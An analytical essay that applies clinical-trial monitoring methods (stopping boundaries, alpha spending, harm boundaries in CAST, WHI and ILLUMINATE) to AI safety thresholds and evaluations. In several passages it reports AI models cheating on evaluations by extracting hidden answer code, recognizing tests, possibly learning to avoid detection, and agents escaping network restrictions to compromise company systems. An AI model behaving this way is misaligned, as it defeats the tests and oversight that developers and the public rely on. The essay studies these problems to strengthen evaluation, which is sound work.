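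Moricizine continued in a redesigned trial, CAST-II. In the original design, everyone took an active drug during the run-in, so the trial could not show whether the first days of treatment were dangerous. The new design gave half the patients a placebo during the two-week run-in. In the final count, 17 patients on moricizine died during the run-in, against 3 on placebo. The board had seen results by arm before the redesign, but the change was legitimate because the investigators declared a new protocol and drew their conclusion about the run-in from patients who enrolled under that protocol.

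*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier warning from a trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in 95 people with suspected heart attacks. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with heart recordings had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the original 48 lorcainide patients had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo, and the recordings left out patients who had died. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, so doctors prescribing similar drugs in between had no way of knowing about the trial, which a registry would at least have listed.

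### Surrogates in AI development

A developer can't use deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack as an endpoint, because the aim is to act before any occur. It must rely on surrogates, such as scores on biology questions or hacking exercises. A model may answer exam questions well but be little help to a novice in a laboratory, or it may score poorly but be useful for a method of attack the testers never considered. Studies that compare people working with and without the model come closer to measuring the harm, but they don't measure it directly. AI developers also can't check their surrogates against catastrophes the way cardiologists could check theirs against deaths in about 1,500 patients.

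Tests of behavior carry a risk that resembles CAST more closely, because training that suppresses visible misbehavior may not remove the underlying tendency. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed cheating and concealment. It was somewhat reassured by how overt the misbehavior was, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

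AI development also has a counterpart to the CAST-II run-in. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test just before release would have come too late to catch this.

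### How precise the current thresholds are

A pre-specified endpoint needs something to measure, a time to measure it and a consequence of the result. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind meet these requirements unevenly.

Anthropic comes closest to defining a threshold numerically. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force from February 2026, described an AI research threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the overall pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace. Doubling productivity could increase the pace by much less, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. There is still no agreed way to measure whether AI has reached the clarified threshold. Shortly before version 3.0,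 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's thresholds describe model capabilities. *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, an agency report in The Free Press Journal, gives the wording of the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, without human help, in multiple hardened, real-world critical systems. The definition doesn't specify how many systems or what success rate. OpenAI's biological threshold is better defined in one respect, because it measures help to novices against a rough comparison group, the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the consequences of reaching each level more clearly than the measurements.

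Google DeepMind defines its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This additional harm is the outcome that matters, but nobody can observe it.

| Developer and threshold | Measurable quantity | When it tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | A doubled pace of progress, with no agreed instrument | Policy sets the timing of its Risk Reports | Published risk analysis; a pause only in some circumstances |
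| OpenAI, "Critical" cybersecurity | None; a description of abilities | Before deployment, and during development for some models | Safeguards required even during development |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift (version 3.0) | Expected harm, with no figure | Policy states a frequency | Conditions for halting deployment and development |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 weakened that commitment.

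In a policy that METR excerpts, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible than numerical ones while understanding of the risks is still developing. Numbers are easy to find, but they may not measure the relevant risk. Perplexity, for instance, measures exactly how well a model predicts text, but it is little help in judging whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The CAST board also wanted flexibility, but it kept a numerical boundary alongside its judgment, and its members were independent of the people running the trial. A developer that interprets its own qualitative threshold has the flexibility without the numerical boundary or the independence.

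With its Astra model, OpenAI used the flexibility to be more cautious. In early August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused the activities involving Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, without waiting for a final finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold. Between those dates, the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A trial statistician would be uneasy about revising the rules while a result was pending. OpenAI didn't use the rewrite to keep Astra below the threshold, but an outsider could establish that only afterwards.

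Earlier changes at Anthropic are harder to judge. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, the company disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It had also replaced the autonomy-testing tasks named in its policy with others it considered stronger. They may well have been, but judging the substitution by medical standards would require knowing whether the staff who chose the new tasks had already seen how the model performed on them. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of several policy revisions, which usefully provide part of what a trial registry does. This record would be more useful if it also covered the tests and scoring rules.

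### One model with three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated during the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

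| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

If a safety policy had set a boundary at 50 hours without saying how to treat cheating, the developer could have reported the model on either side of it. METR did have a rule, so it was not choosing its preferred result afterwards. But the rule depends on detecting cheating and deciding what qualifies, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating attempts is like excluding trial patients who stopped taking their pills. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Those tasks were already scarce, with only 5 of the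 228 in the suite designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR considered none of the three values robust. It judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may have been right, but the endpoint METR had planned to use contributed little to it.

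Even a perfect scoring rule fails if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models material from both tests and real use. Shown one item of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a human baseline. These figures measure recognition, not whether models act on it, and newer models may recognize tests better. METR reported, without giving a rate, that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Medicine handles a similar problem by blinding patients, and an evaluator can try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training, as reported in The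 Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that developers track how often models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further progress.

### A checklist for AI endpoints

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a checkable answer about who controls an AI system must include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. An endpoint also needs a rule for producing the number. To judge whether a developer specified one in advance, a reader can ask:

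- What harm does the measurement stand in for, and what evidence connects the two?
- Would two teams with the same transcripts calculate the same score? The plan should cover cheating, refusals and crashed runs, as well as how hard the testers must try to bring out the model's full ability.
- Is there a dated copy of the plan, public or held by an outsider, from before the first test of this model?
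- Which checkpoint or date triggers the test, and does it come early enough to cover training and internal use?
- What result triggers which action, and who has to carry it out?
- What happens if the result is ambiguous? "We cannot rule it out" should lead to an action chosen beforehand.
- How will the testers find out whether the model recognized the test, and how much recognition would make the result unusable?
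- If anything changed after testing began, had the people who changed it seen the model's results?

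## Why repeated looks at the data mislead, and how stopping boundaries correct for it

A trial with a clear endpoint and a fixed scoring rule can still mislead if the people running it test the endpoint repeatedly and stop the first time the p-value drops below 0.05. Extra looks at the data raise the false-positive rate, much as extra endpoints do, and even a few looks raise it enough to matter.

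Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate. Someone who keeps testing forever will eventually find a significant difference between two identical treatments, but it was unclear whether the problem was serious within the first 50 tests or only after a very large number. They found that it was serious after only a few, since five tests at the 5% level give a false-positive rate of about 14%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, lists the rates for longer series.

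| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests, each at the 5% level, would give an overall false-positive rate of 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The rate for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulate a trial of two treatments that both succeed 30% of the time. After 143 patients per arm, about 40% of the way through, one arm has 45 successes and the other has 29 (p = 0.042). With one fewer patient in each arm, the difference is not significant. At the end of the trial the gap is still 16 successes, but in the larger sample its p-value is 0.21.

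Researchers used to look at data during a trial with few safeguards. Pocock surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analyzed their results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

### Three boundaries for five looks

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that a useless treatment has only a 5% chance of crossing the boundary across all the looks combined. Klim McPherson explained this to doctors in a two-page note in 1974, which Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. For ten looks, he recommended a significance threshold of 1.07% at each.

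Statisticians can spread the strictness across the looks in different ways. The table below gives the three best-known boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced looks. The test statistic, z, is the difference between the arms measured in standard errors, and the p-values are two-sided.

| Look | Pocock: z (p) | O'Brien-Fleming: z (p) | Haybittle-Peto: z (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
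| 2 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.63 (0.0084) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 (final) | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look j is 2.04 × √(5/j), which makes it very strict at first and close to the ordinary threshold at the end. Haybittle-Peto sets the p-value threshold at 0.001 for every interim analysis and leaves the final threshold at 0.05. Four interim looks at 0.1% each can therefore raise the false-positive rate above 5%, but by at most 0.4 percentage points.

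Suppose researchers plan to analyze the results of a new drug trial after every 40 deaths and to end the trial at 200. The arms are the same size, so z is roughly the difference in deaths between them divided by the square root of total deaths. The results below are invented.

| Look | Deaths, new drug | Deaths, control | z (p) | Apparent reduction in deaths | Rule that first calls for stopping |
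|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 27 | 2.21 (0.027) | 52% | Uncorrected 0.05 |
| 2 | 29 | 51 | 2.46 (0.014) | 43% | Pocock |
| 3 | 45 | 75 | 2.74 (0.006) | 40% | O'Brien-Fleming |
| 4 | 65 | 95 | 2.37 (0.018) | 32% | None |
| 5 | 85 | 115 | 2.12 (0.034) | 26% | Haybittle-Peto |

The trial ends with a finding of benefit under every rule, but the stopping time and the estimated benefit differ. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary here requires a difference of about 29 deaths between the arms at any look, which early on would take an extreme imbalance, such as 35 deaths against 5. Pocock's boundary requires a difference of only 16 deaths at the first look but 35 at the last. Stopping at the second look would have prevented some of the later deaths in the control arm, where 64 people died between then and the end of the trial, compared with 56 on the new drug.

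Pocock's boundary makes significance harder to reach at the final analysis. If this trial had continued after the second look, its final z of 2.12 would have fallen short of 2.41, although the same result would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis. Pocock shows the same effect in a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. After five looks, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, above the threshold of 0.0158, and he called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

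According to Gluud and Thorlund, statisticians debated these choices for two decades, and by the late 1990s or early 2000s most favored conservative boundaries such as O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto. These boundaries make sense for a drug that millions may take, because a false positive would have serious consequences and a trial that runs to the end keeps nearly its full chance of success. They are less obviously right when waiting leads to deaths. This reasoning does not apply to evidence of harm, for which boards often use a separate boundary.

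### Spending the false-positive rate

To use the O'Brien-Fleming or Pocock boundaries, designers must know in advance how many looks there will be and when. Boards can't always keep to that schedule, because deaths may occur faster than expected or published results from another trial may make an extra look urgent.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with alpha spending. Alpha (α) is the total false-positive rate, usually 5%. The designers choose a function that sets how much of it the trial may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned information has arrived. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the planned total. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) gives the two standard functions, which approximate the O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock boundaries:

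- O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.96 when α is 5%;
- Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

Both functions start at zero and reach α when t is 1. By the time 20% of the deaths have occurred, the O'Brien-Fleming type has spent about 0.001 percentage points and the Pocock type about 1.5.

At the first look, the statistician sets the boundary c₁ so that a useless drug would cross it with probability α(t₁). At the second look, the statistician chooses c₂ so that a useless drug would stay inside c₁ and then cross c₂ with probability α(t₂) − α(t₁). Later looks work the same way. The calculation uses the timing of past looks but not future ones, so the board can add an unplanned look.

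For example, a trial using an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function might plan one interim analysis at the halfway point, which uses 0.56 percentage points of the 5% false-positive allowance. If the board then wants an extra look 70% of the way through, the function allows a total of 1.92 points by that time, leaving 1.36 for the extra look. The final analysis gets the remaining 3.08 points, so the total is still 5%.

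Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots from the brain after a stroke. The trial used the spending approach, with looks planned when 25%, 50% and 75% of patients had completed follow-up. At the first look, 174 of the planned 690 patients had done so. The p-value was 0.004, below the boundary of 0.0125, so the trial stopped. By then 221 patients had enrolled, and including all of them hardly changed the estimated benefit.

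The guarantee assumes that the results don't determine when the board looks, so a board weakens the guarantee if it schedules an extra analysis because the drug is just short of the boundary. The method also requires a planned total, because nobody can calculate t without one.

### Why early stopping exaggerates the benefit

Boundaries control how often a useless drug appears to work, but they don't make the estimate of a drug's effect accurate when a trial stops early. The running estimate fluctuates around the truth, and it is more likely to cross a boundary for benefit when it is too high by chance. In the invented trial, the estimated reduction in deaths was 43% when the results crossed Pocock's boundary and 26% at the end.

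Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured the exaggeration in published research. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that had not stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results decided which trials were similar enough to match. Relative risk is the risk on the new treatment divided by the risk in the control arm. For each question, the team divided the relative risk in the trials that had stopped early by the relative risk in the others.

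The relative risk in trials stopped early was on average 0.71 times that in the other trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would on average show about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit. The exaggeration was greatest in stopped trials with few outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

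| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

Whether a stopped trial had used a formal stopping rule made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the number of events.

Several statisticians objected in letters to *JAMA*, published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that the team had sorted trials by their results and then found that the results differed. They compared this to moving the patients who did well into the treatment arm after the trial ended. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that even when a set of trials is right on average, the ones that stop early will have the largest effects. In their view, leaving those trials out of a combined analysis would create a bias where none existed.

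Bassler's co-authors replied that they had also compared the stopped trials with all trials on the same question, including the stopped ones. That comparison gave a ratio of 0.85, so some exaggeration remained. The objection still applies to the 0.71 ratio, because removing the luckiest trials from the comparison group makes it underestimate the treatment's benefit.

*Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure* (Law, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how both sides can be right. A drug has no effect, and each trial of it stops halfway if the drug is ahead and otherwise runs to the end. Half of the trials stop, and they overestimate the effect by an average of B. The other half are behind by an average of B at the halfway point. Their later patients show no effect on average, so they finish behind by B/2. The completed trials have twice as many patients,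 so the average weighted by number of patients is (B − 2 × B/2)/3, or zero. Combining all the trials therefore gives the right answer, even though each stopped trial exaggerates the effect. By 2013, Bassler, Montori and colleagues accepted in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* that the average bias in combined analyses is trivial if the trials had appropriate stopping rules.

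When a trial stops early, doctors often have no other trial to rely on, because its publication discourages others from running one. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials to estimate the error from relying on a stopped trial alone. Half the simulated drugs did nothing, and most of the rest had modest effects. Among trials that stopped early, the median observed reduction in risk was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. The typical overestimate was 15 percentage points, compared with 5 when the same kind of trial ran to completion. The drug was harmful in fewer than 1% of the stopped trials, but overestimating the benefit still matters when a doctor has to weigh it against side effects or price.

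Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming pointed out in their letter to *JAMA* that statisticians can adjust the estimate downward. They thought it would be wrong to keep randomizing patients to an inferior treatment just to measure more precisely how much worse it is. That seems right for a treatment that saves lives, but the adjustment only helps if researchers use it. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a 2005 review of 143 such trials, found that 129 did not report an adjusted analysis.

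### Whether the stopping rule changes the evidence

The corrections described so far can lead to different conclusions from identical data, which some statisticians find absurd. Suppose two teams each end with 85 deaths on the new drug and 115 in the control arm. The team that planned a single analysis can claim a significant benefit, but the team that planned five looks with Pocock's boundary can't.

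Bayesian statisticians avoid this. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution for what they believe about the drug's effect before the trial, and use the data to update it to a posterior. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the number of looks doesn't matter. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that it is entirely appropriate to collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven" (quoted in Zhou and Ji, 2021, *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*). On this view, a board could stop at any look where the probability that the drug works exceeds, say, 95%.

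Critics reply that such a rule would approve useless drugs too often. For a 95% threshold and a prior that treats large effects as plausible, Zhou and Ji calculate a false-positive rate of 5% with one look, 13% with five and 39% with a thousand. People who require long-run error control find this unacceptable. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, describes Armitage as treating control of error probabilities as a primary requirement.

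Bayesians answer that this rate assumes the drug doesn't work, which nobody knows. They think a regulator who has the data should care about the probability that the approved drug is useless *given those data*. They also deny that a sponsor can reach a 95% probability that the drug works just by enrolling more patients. If the probability is 94% now, its expected value after the next patient is still 94%, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, cancel out.

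The two sides agree on the mathematics. If the effects of real drugs follow the prior, at least 95% of the drugs that pass a 95% threshold do work, however often the board looks. But if the prior is too optimistic, this no longer holds, and extra looks give a useless drug more chances to pass. Zhou and Ji show that a much more skeptical prior, which treats anything but a tiny effect as unlikely, brings the false-positive rate for five looks back to 5%, as a stopping boundary would.

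A sponsor that chooses its own prior also chooses how hard its drug is to approve, so regulators want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the sponsor's beliefs. FDA generally recommends that Bayesian designs demonstrate control of the false-positive rate. The trial of the COVID-19 vaccine BNT162b2 used a Bayesian analysis with four planned interim looks, and its designers set the boundaries to keep the overall false-positive rate at 2.5%.

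### Retesting a model until it passes

When an AI developer tests a model, fixes what failed and tests again, each retest raises the chance of a false positive, just as each extra look at trial data does. In this case, a false positive is an unsafe model that passes.

Suppose a developer considers a model unsafe if it complies with 5% or more of dangerous requests. The model passes the test if it refuses all 45 such requests. A model that complies with exactly 5% has about a 10% chance of passing (0.95^45). If the developer tests five such versions, each with new requests, and releases the first to pass, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten attempts it is 65%. The passing score also exaggerates safety, much as a trial stopped early exaggerates benefit, because it shows no compliance when the true rate is 5%.

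Repeated testing makes an unsafe release more likely if any pass permits release, but less likely if any failure stops it. If the developer required a model to pass all five tests rather than any one of them, an unsafe model would get through about once in 100,000 attempts. This rule would also block more safe models, since one with a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 77% of the time.

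The 41% assumes that every version is still unsafe, that each has the same 10% chance of passing, and that one result is no help in predicting the next. Successive checkpoints of one model violate these assumptions, because each checkpoint inherits most of its behavior from the one before and the developer has seen the earlier failures. The errors can go in either direction:

- If the developer reuses the same 45 requests and the fix changes little, a model that failed once will probably fail again. Five attempts may then be hardly more dangerous than one.
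- If the developer trains the model on the requests it failed, the model may learn to refuse those and still comply with others. Suppose its chance of passing rises from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% over five attempts. The chance of at least one pass is then 85%.

The second case is more worrying, because the developer has an incentive to make the model pass. METR's concern that later models may misbehave less because they have learned to avoid detection is an example of it. (A fix may also work, of course, in which case the pass is correct. But the developer can't tell that from the pass alone.)

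The Bayesian argument requires counting all the data, including the failures. Suppose a safe model passes the test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10%. If the fixes changed nothing important, four failures followed by a pass multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by 729. If the last fix produced what is effectively a new model, only the pass counts, and it multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. The developer and its critics would mostly disagree about which description is closer to the truth, so evidence about what the fix changed may be more useful than another test.

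The simplest correction is to fix the number of attempts and divide the acceptable error among them. To keep the total at 10% over five attempts, each test must let an unsafe model through no more than 2% of the time. In the example, the model must then refuse 77 requests in a row instead of 45, which adds little work to an automated test but a lot to a study with human participants. This correction works even if the results are related, provided that each test's error rate stays within 2% after the developer has responded to earlier failures. To make that credible, each attempt needs new requests that the developer hasn't seen, preferably held by an outsider.

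If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the developer can adapt alpha spending and allow a false-positive rate of 5% for the first attempt, 2.5% for the second, 1.25% for the third and so on. The total never exceeds 10%, although the tests soon become very demanding, which seems appropriate for a model that has failed many times.

A newer method, the e-value, allows unplanned looks at the data on a single version, and *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies it to medicine. An e-value is a running score that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whenever and however often anyone looks. It needs no planned total, so it suits AI testing better than the Lan-DeMets method does. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model complies with at least 5% of dangerous requests,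 and the alternative is that it complies with 1%. An evaluator could multiply the score by 0.99/0.95 for each refusal and by 0.01/0.05 for each compliance. If the model refused everything, the score would reach 20 after 73 requests. A fixed-length test with the same 5% error rate would need 59. The evaluator has to reset the score to 1 after each fix to the model, and each restart counts as a separate attempt. With five attempts, the evaluator would need a threshold of 100 to keep the total error at 5%.

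All of these corrections depend on knowing how many attempts there were. Outsiders cannot apply them if a developer reports only the successful test, so the record should list every attempt, including those abandoned partway, with the version tested, the result and what changed since the previous attempt.

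## Setting different boundaries for harm, benefit and futility

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries are usually symmetric, so stopping a trial for harm takes evidence as strong as stopping it for benefit. Monitoring boards often want to act on weaker evidence of harm, partly because wrongly stopping for benefit may lead doctors to give a useless drug to millions of people. Wrongly stopping for harm deprives patients of a drug that might have helped them, but a sponsor can run another trial. Volunteers also shouldn't have to keep taking an unapproved drug until statisticians are certain that it kills people, as the planners of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recognized.

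### How designers build an asymmetric boundary

DeMets and Ware (1982), in *Asymmetric Group Sequential Boundaries for Monitoring Clinical-Trials*, proposed a method for trials that are essentially one-sided, such as a comparison with a placebo, where the question is whether the treatment works. The method makes it fairly easy to stop early if the treatment looks ineffective or harmful, but keeps the strict O'Brien-Fleming standard for stopping early for benefit. Kim and DeMets (1987), in *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential-Tests*, extended alpha spending to asymmetric boundaries, so designers can set each side's share of the false-positive rate and the schedule for spending it.

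Suppose a board again looks at the results after every 40 deaths, up to 200. For benefit, the designers use the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of crossing. For harm, they use a Pocock boundary, which the same drug has a 5% chance of crossing. It calls for stopping if z reaches 2.12 in the direction of harm at any look. If the arms are the same size, these are the smallest imbalances in deaths that would stop the trial at the four interim looks:

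| Look | Total deaths | Stop for harm (drug vs control) | Stop for benefit (drug vs control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 27 vs 13 | 5 vs 35 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 vs 30 | 25 vs 55 |
| 3 | 120 | 72 vs 48 | 45 vs 75 |
| 4 | 160 | 94 vs 66 | 65 vs 95 |

At the first look, 14 extra deaths on the drug are enough to stop for harm, but stopping for benefit takes 30 fewer deaths. The two requirements are almost equal by the fourth look, so the asymmetry matters most when there is little data. With this harm boundary, a drug with no effect on survival has a 5% chance of looking harmful enough to stop the trial. That mistake is fairly minor because the drug doesn't improve survival, and a drug that works is much less likely to cross the harm boundary.

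### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a US government research program, compared estrogen plus progestin with a placebo in 16,608 mostly healthy women past menopause. Many doctors believed hormones protected the heart. Observational studies, which compare women who happen to take hormones with women who don't, had suggested a 40% to 50% lower risk of heart disease. The trial's primary endpoint was coronary heart disease, and breast cancer was the main harm to watch for (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*). The investigators planned to finish in 2005.

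Hormones could plausibly help with some diseases and worsen others, so the Women's Health Initiative statisticians needed to know how the board would weigh a mixed result. They wrote out hypothetical interim results, asked each board member whether they would stop the trial, continue it or were undecided, and then built boundaries that matched the answers (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007, *Monitoring and reporting of the Women’s Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*).

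The plan allowed a 5% two-sided false-positive rate for benefit but 10% for harm, because the participants were healthy volunteers. It also used a global index, which recorded the first time a woman had any of eight events: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast, endometrial or colorectal cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. A discussion of stopping for harm required one disease to cross its own boundary and the global index to have a z-score below −1, indicating harm. The table shows the results at the tenth look, in spring 2002.

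| Comparison | Boundary (z) | Result (z) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, benefit | 2.68 | −1.23 |
| Breast cancer, harm | −2.32 | −3.19 |
| Stroke, harm | −3.25 | −2.33 |
| Global index, harm | −1.00 | −1.62 |

Breast cancer was the only outcome for which the plan required less evidence of harm than of benefit. For the other outcomes, the statisticians divided the 10% among seven diseases or causes of death, since checking many outcomes produces more false alarms. Harm to the heart therefore required a z of −3.25, stronger evidence than the 2.68 required for benefit. A board that watches for many kinds of harm can easily end up requiring stronger evidence of harm than of benefit, even if it meant to be cautious.

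The result also depended on how much weight the test gave to early cases. The designers expected hormones to take years to affect disease, so they gave early cases little weight. For breast cancer, the weight rose from zero at enrollment to its full value after ten years. Without the weights, z for breast cancer was −2.05, which was inside the boundary. The designers had fixed the weights in advance, so the weighted result counted. But weighting also made the test insensitive to heart attacks and strokes soon after enrollment. In 1998 another trial of the same hormones, in women who already had heart disease, reported extra heart trouble in the first year, and the WHI board asked to see unweighted results too. In 2000 and again in 2001, at the board's request, investigators warned participants about heart attacks, strokes and clots while the trial continued.

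After the breast cancer result crossed its boundary, the statisticians repeated the analysis with two more months of data. The z-score was now −2.92, still past the boundary, and on May 31, 2002 the board recommended stopping. Rossouw and colleagues estimate that 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year would have 8 more breast cancers, 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more clots in the lung. They would also have 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Death rates in the two arms were almost identical.

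The published paper used the simpler unweighted analysis, which put the increase in breast cancer at 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 59%. Some critics therefore considered the finding weak. With longer follow-up, the estimate was 28% and the interval 11% to 48%, according to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*. Cancer World's *20 year WHI follow up study finds oestrogen selectively protects* reports that the extra cancers had no effect on mortality after 20 years. The increase that crossed the boundary was therefore real, though how to weigh it against the reduction in fractures remained a matter of judgment.

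A parallel trial of estrogen alone ended in 2004 without crossing any boundary. Its stroke result, at −2.54, was approaching the limit of −2.79, and the trial showed no sign of benefit to the heart. The board could not agree on a recommendation, so the sponsor convened a second committee and then stopped the trial.

### Torcetrapib and a boundary on deaths

The Pfizer-sponsored ILLUMINATE trial had a simpler harm boundary. Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and cardiologists hoped this would prevent heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that the trial randomized 15,067 patients to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or to atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen 72% and their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen 25%.

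The monitoring board reviewed major events every month. On December 1, 2006, it found 82 deaths in the torcetrapib arm and 51 in the other. Pfizer told the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006) that the boundary for mortality was a p-value of 0.01. The simple calculation from the table above gives a z of 2.69 and a p-value of 0.007, so the result crossed the boundary. It would not have crossed with two fewer deaths on torcetrapib. The Haybittle-Peto threshold of 0.001 would have required a gap of about 38 deaths between the arms, rather than 31.

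Pfizer stopped the trial and all development of the drug the next day. According to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), nobody at Pfizer had seen the data before December 2, and a month earlier the board had told the company there was no reason to stop. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days out of a planned four and a half years. Barter and colleagues put the final increase in the death rate at 58% (confidence interval 14% to 119%) but could not identify the mechanism.

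A board that applied a 1% threshold every month for two years would accept a total false-positive rate above 5%. This seems reasonable for a drug with no proven benefit when the possible harm is death.

### Futility and conditional power

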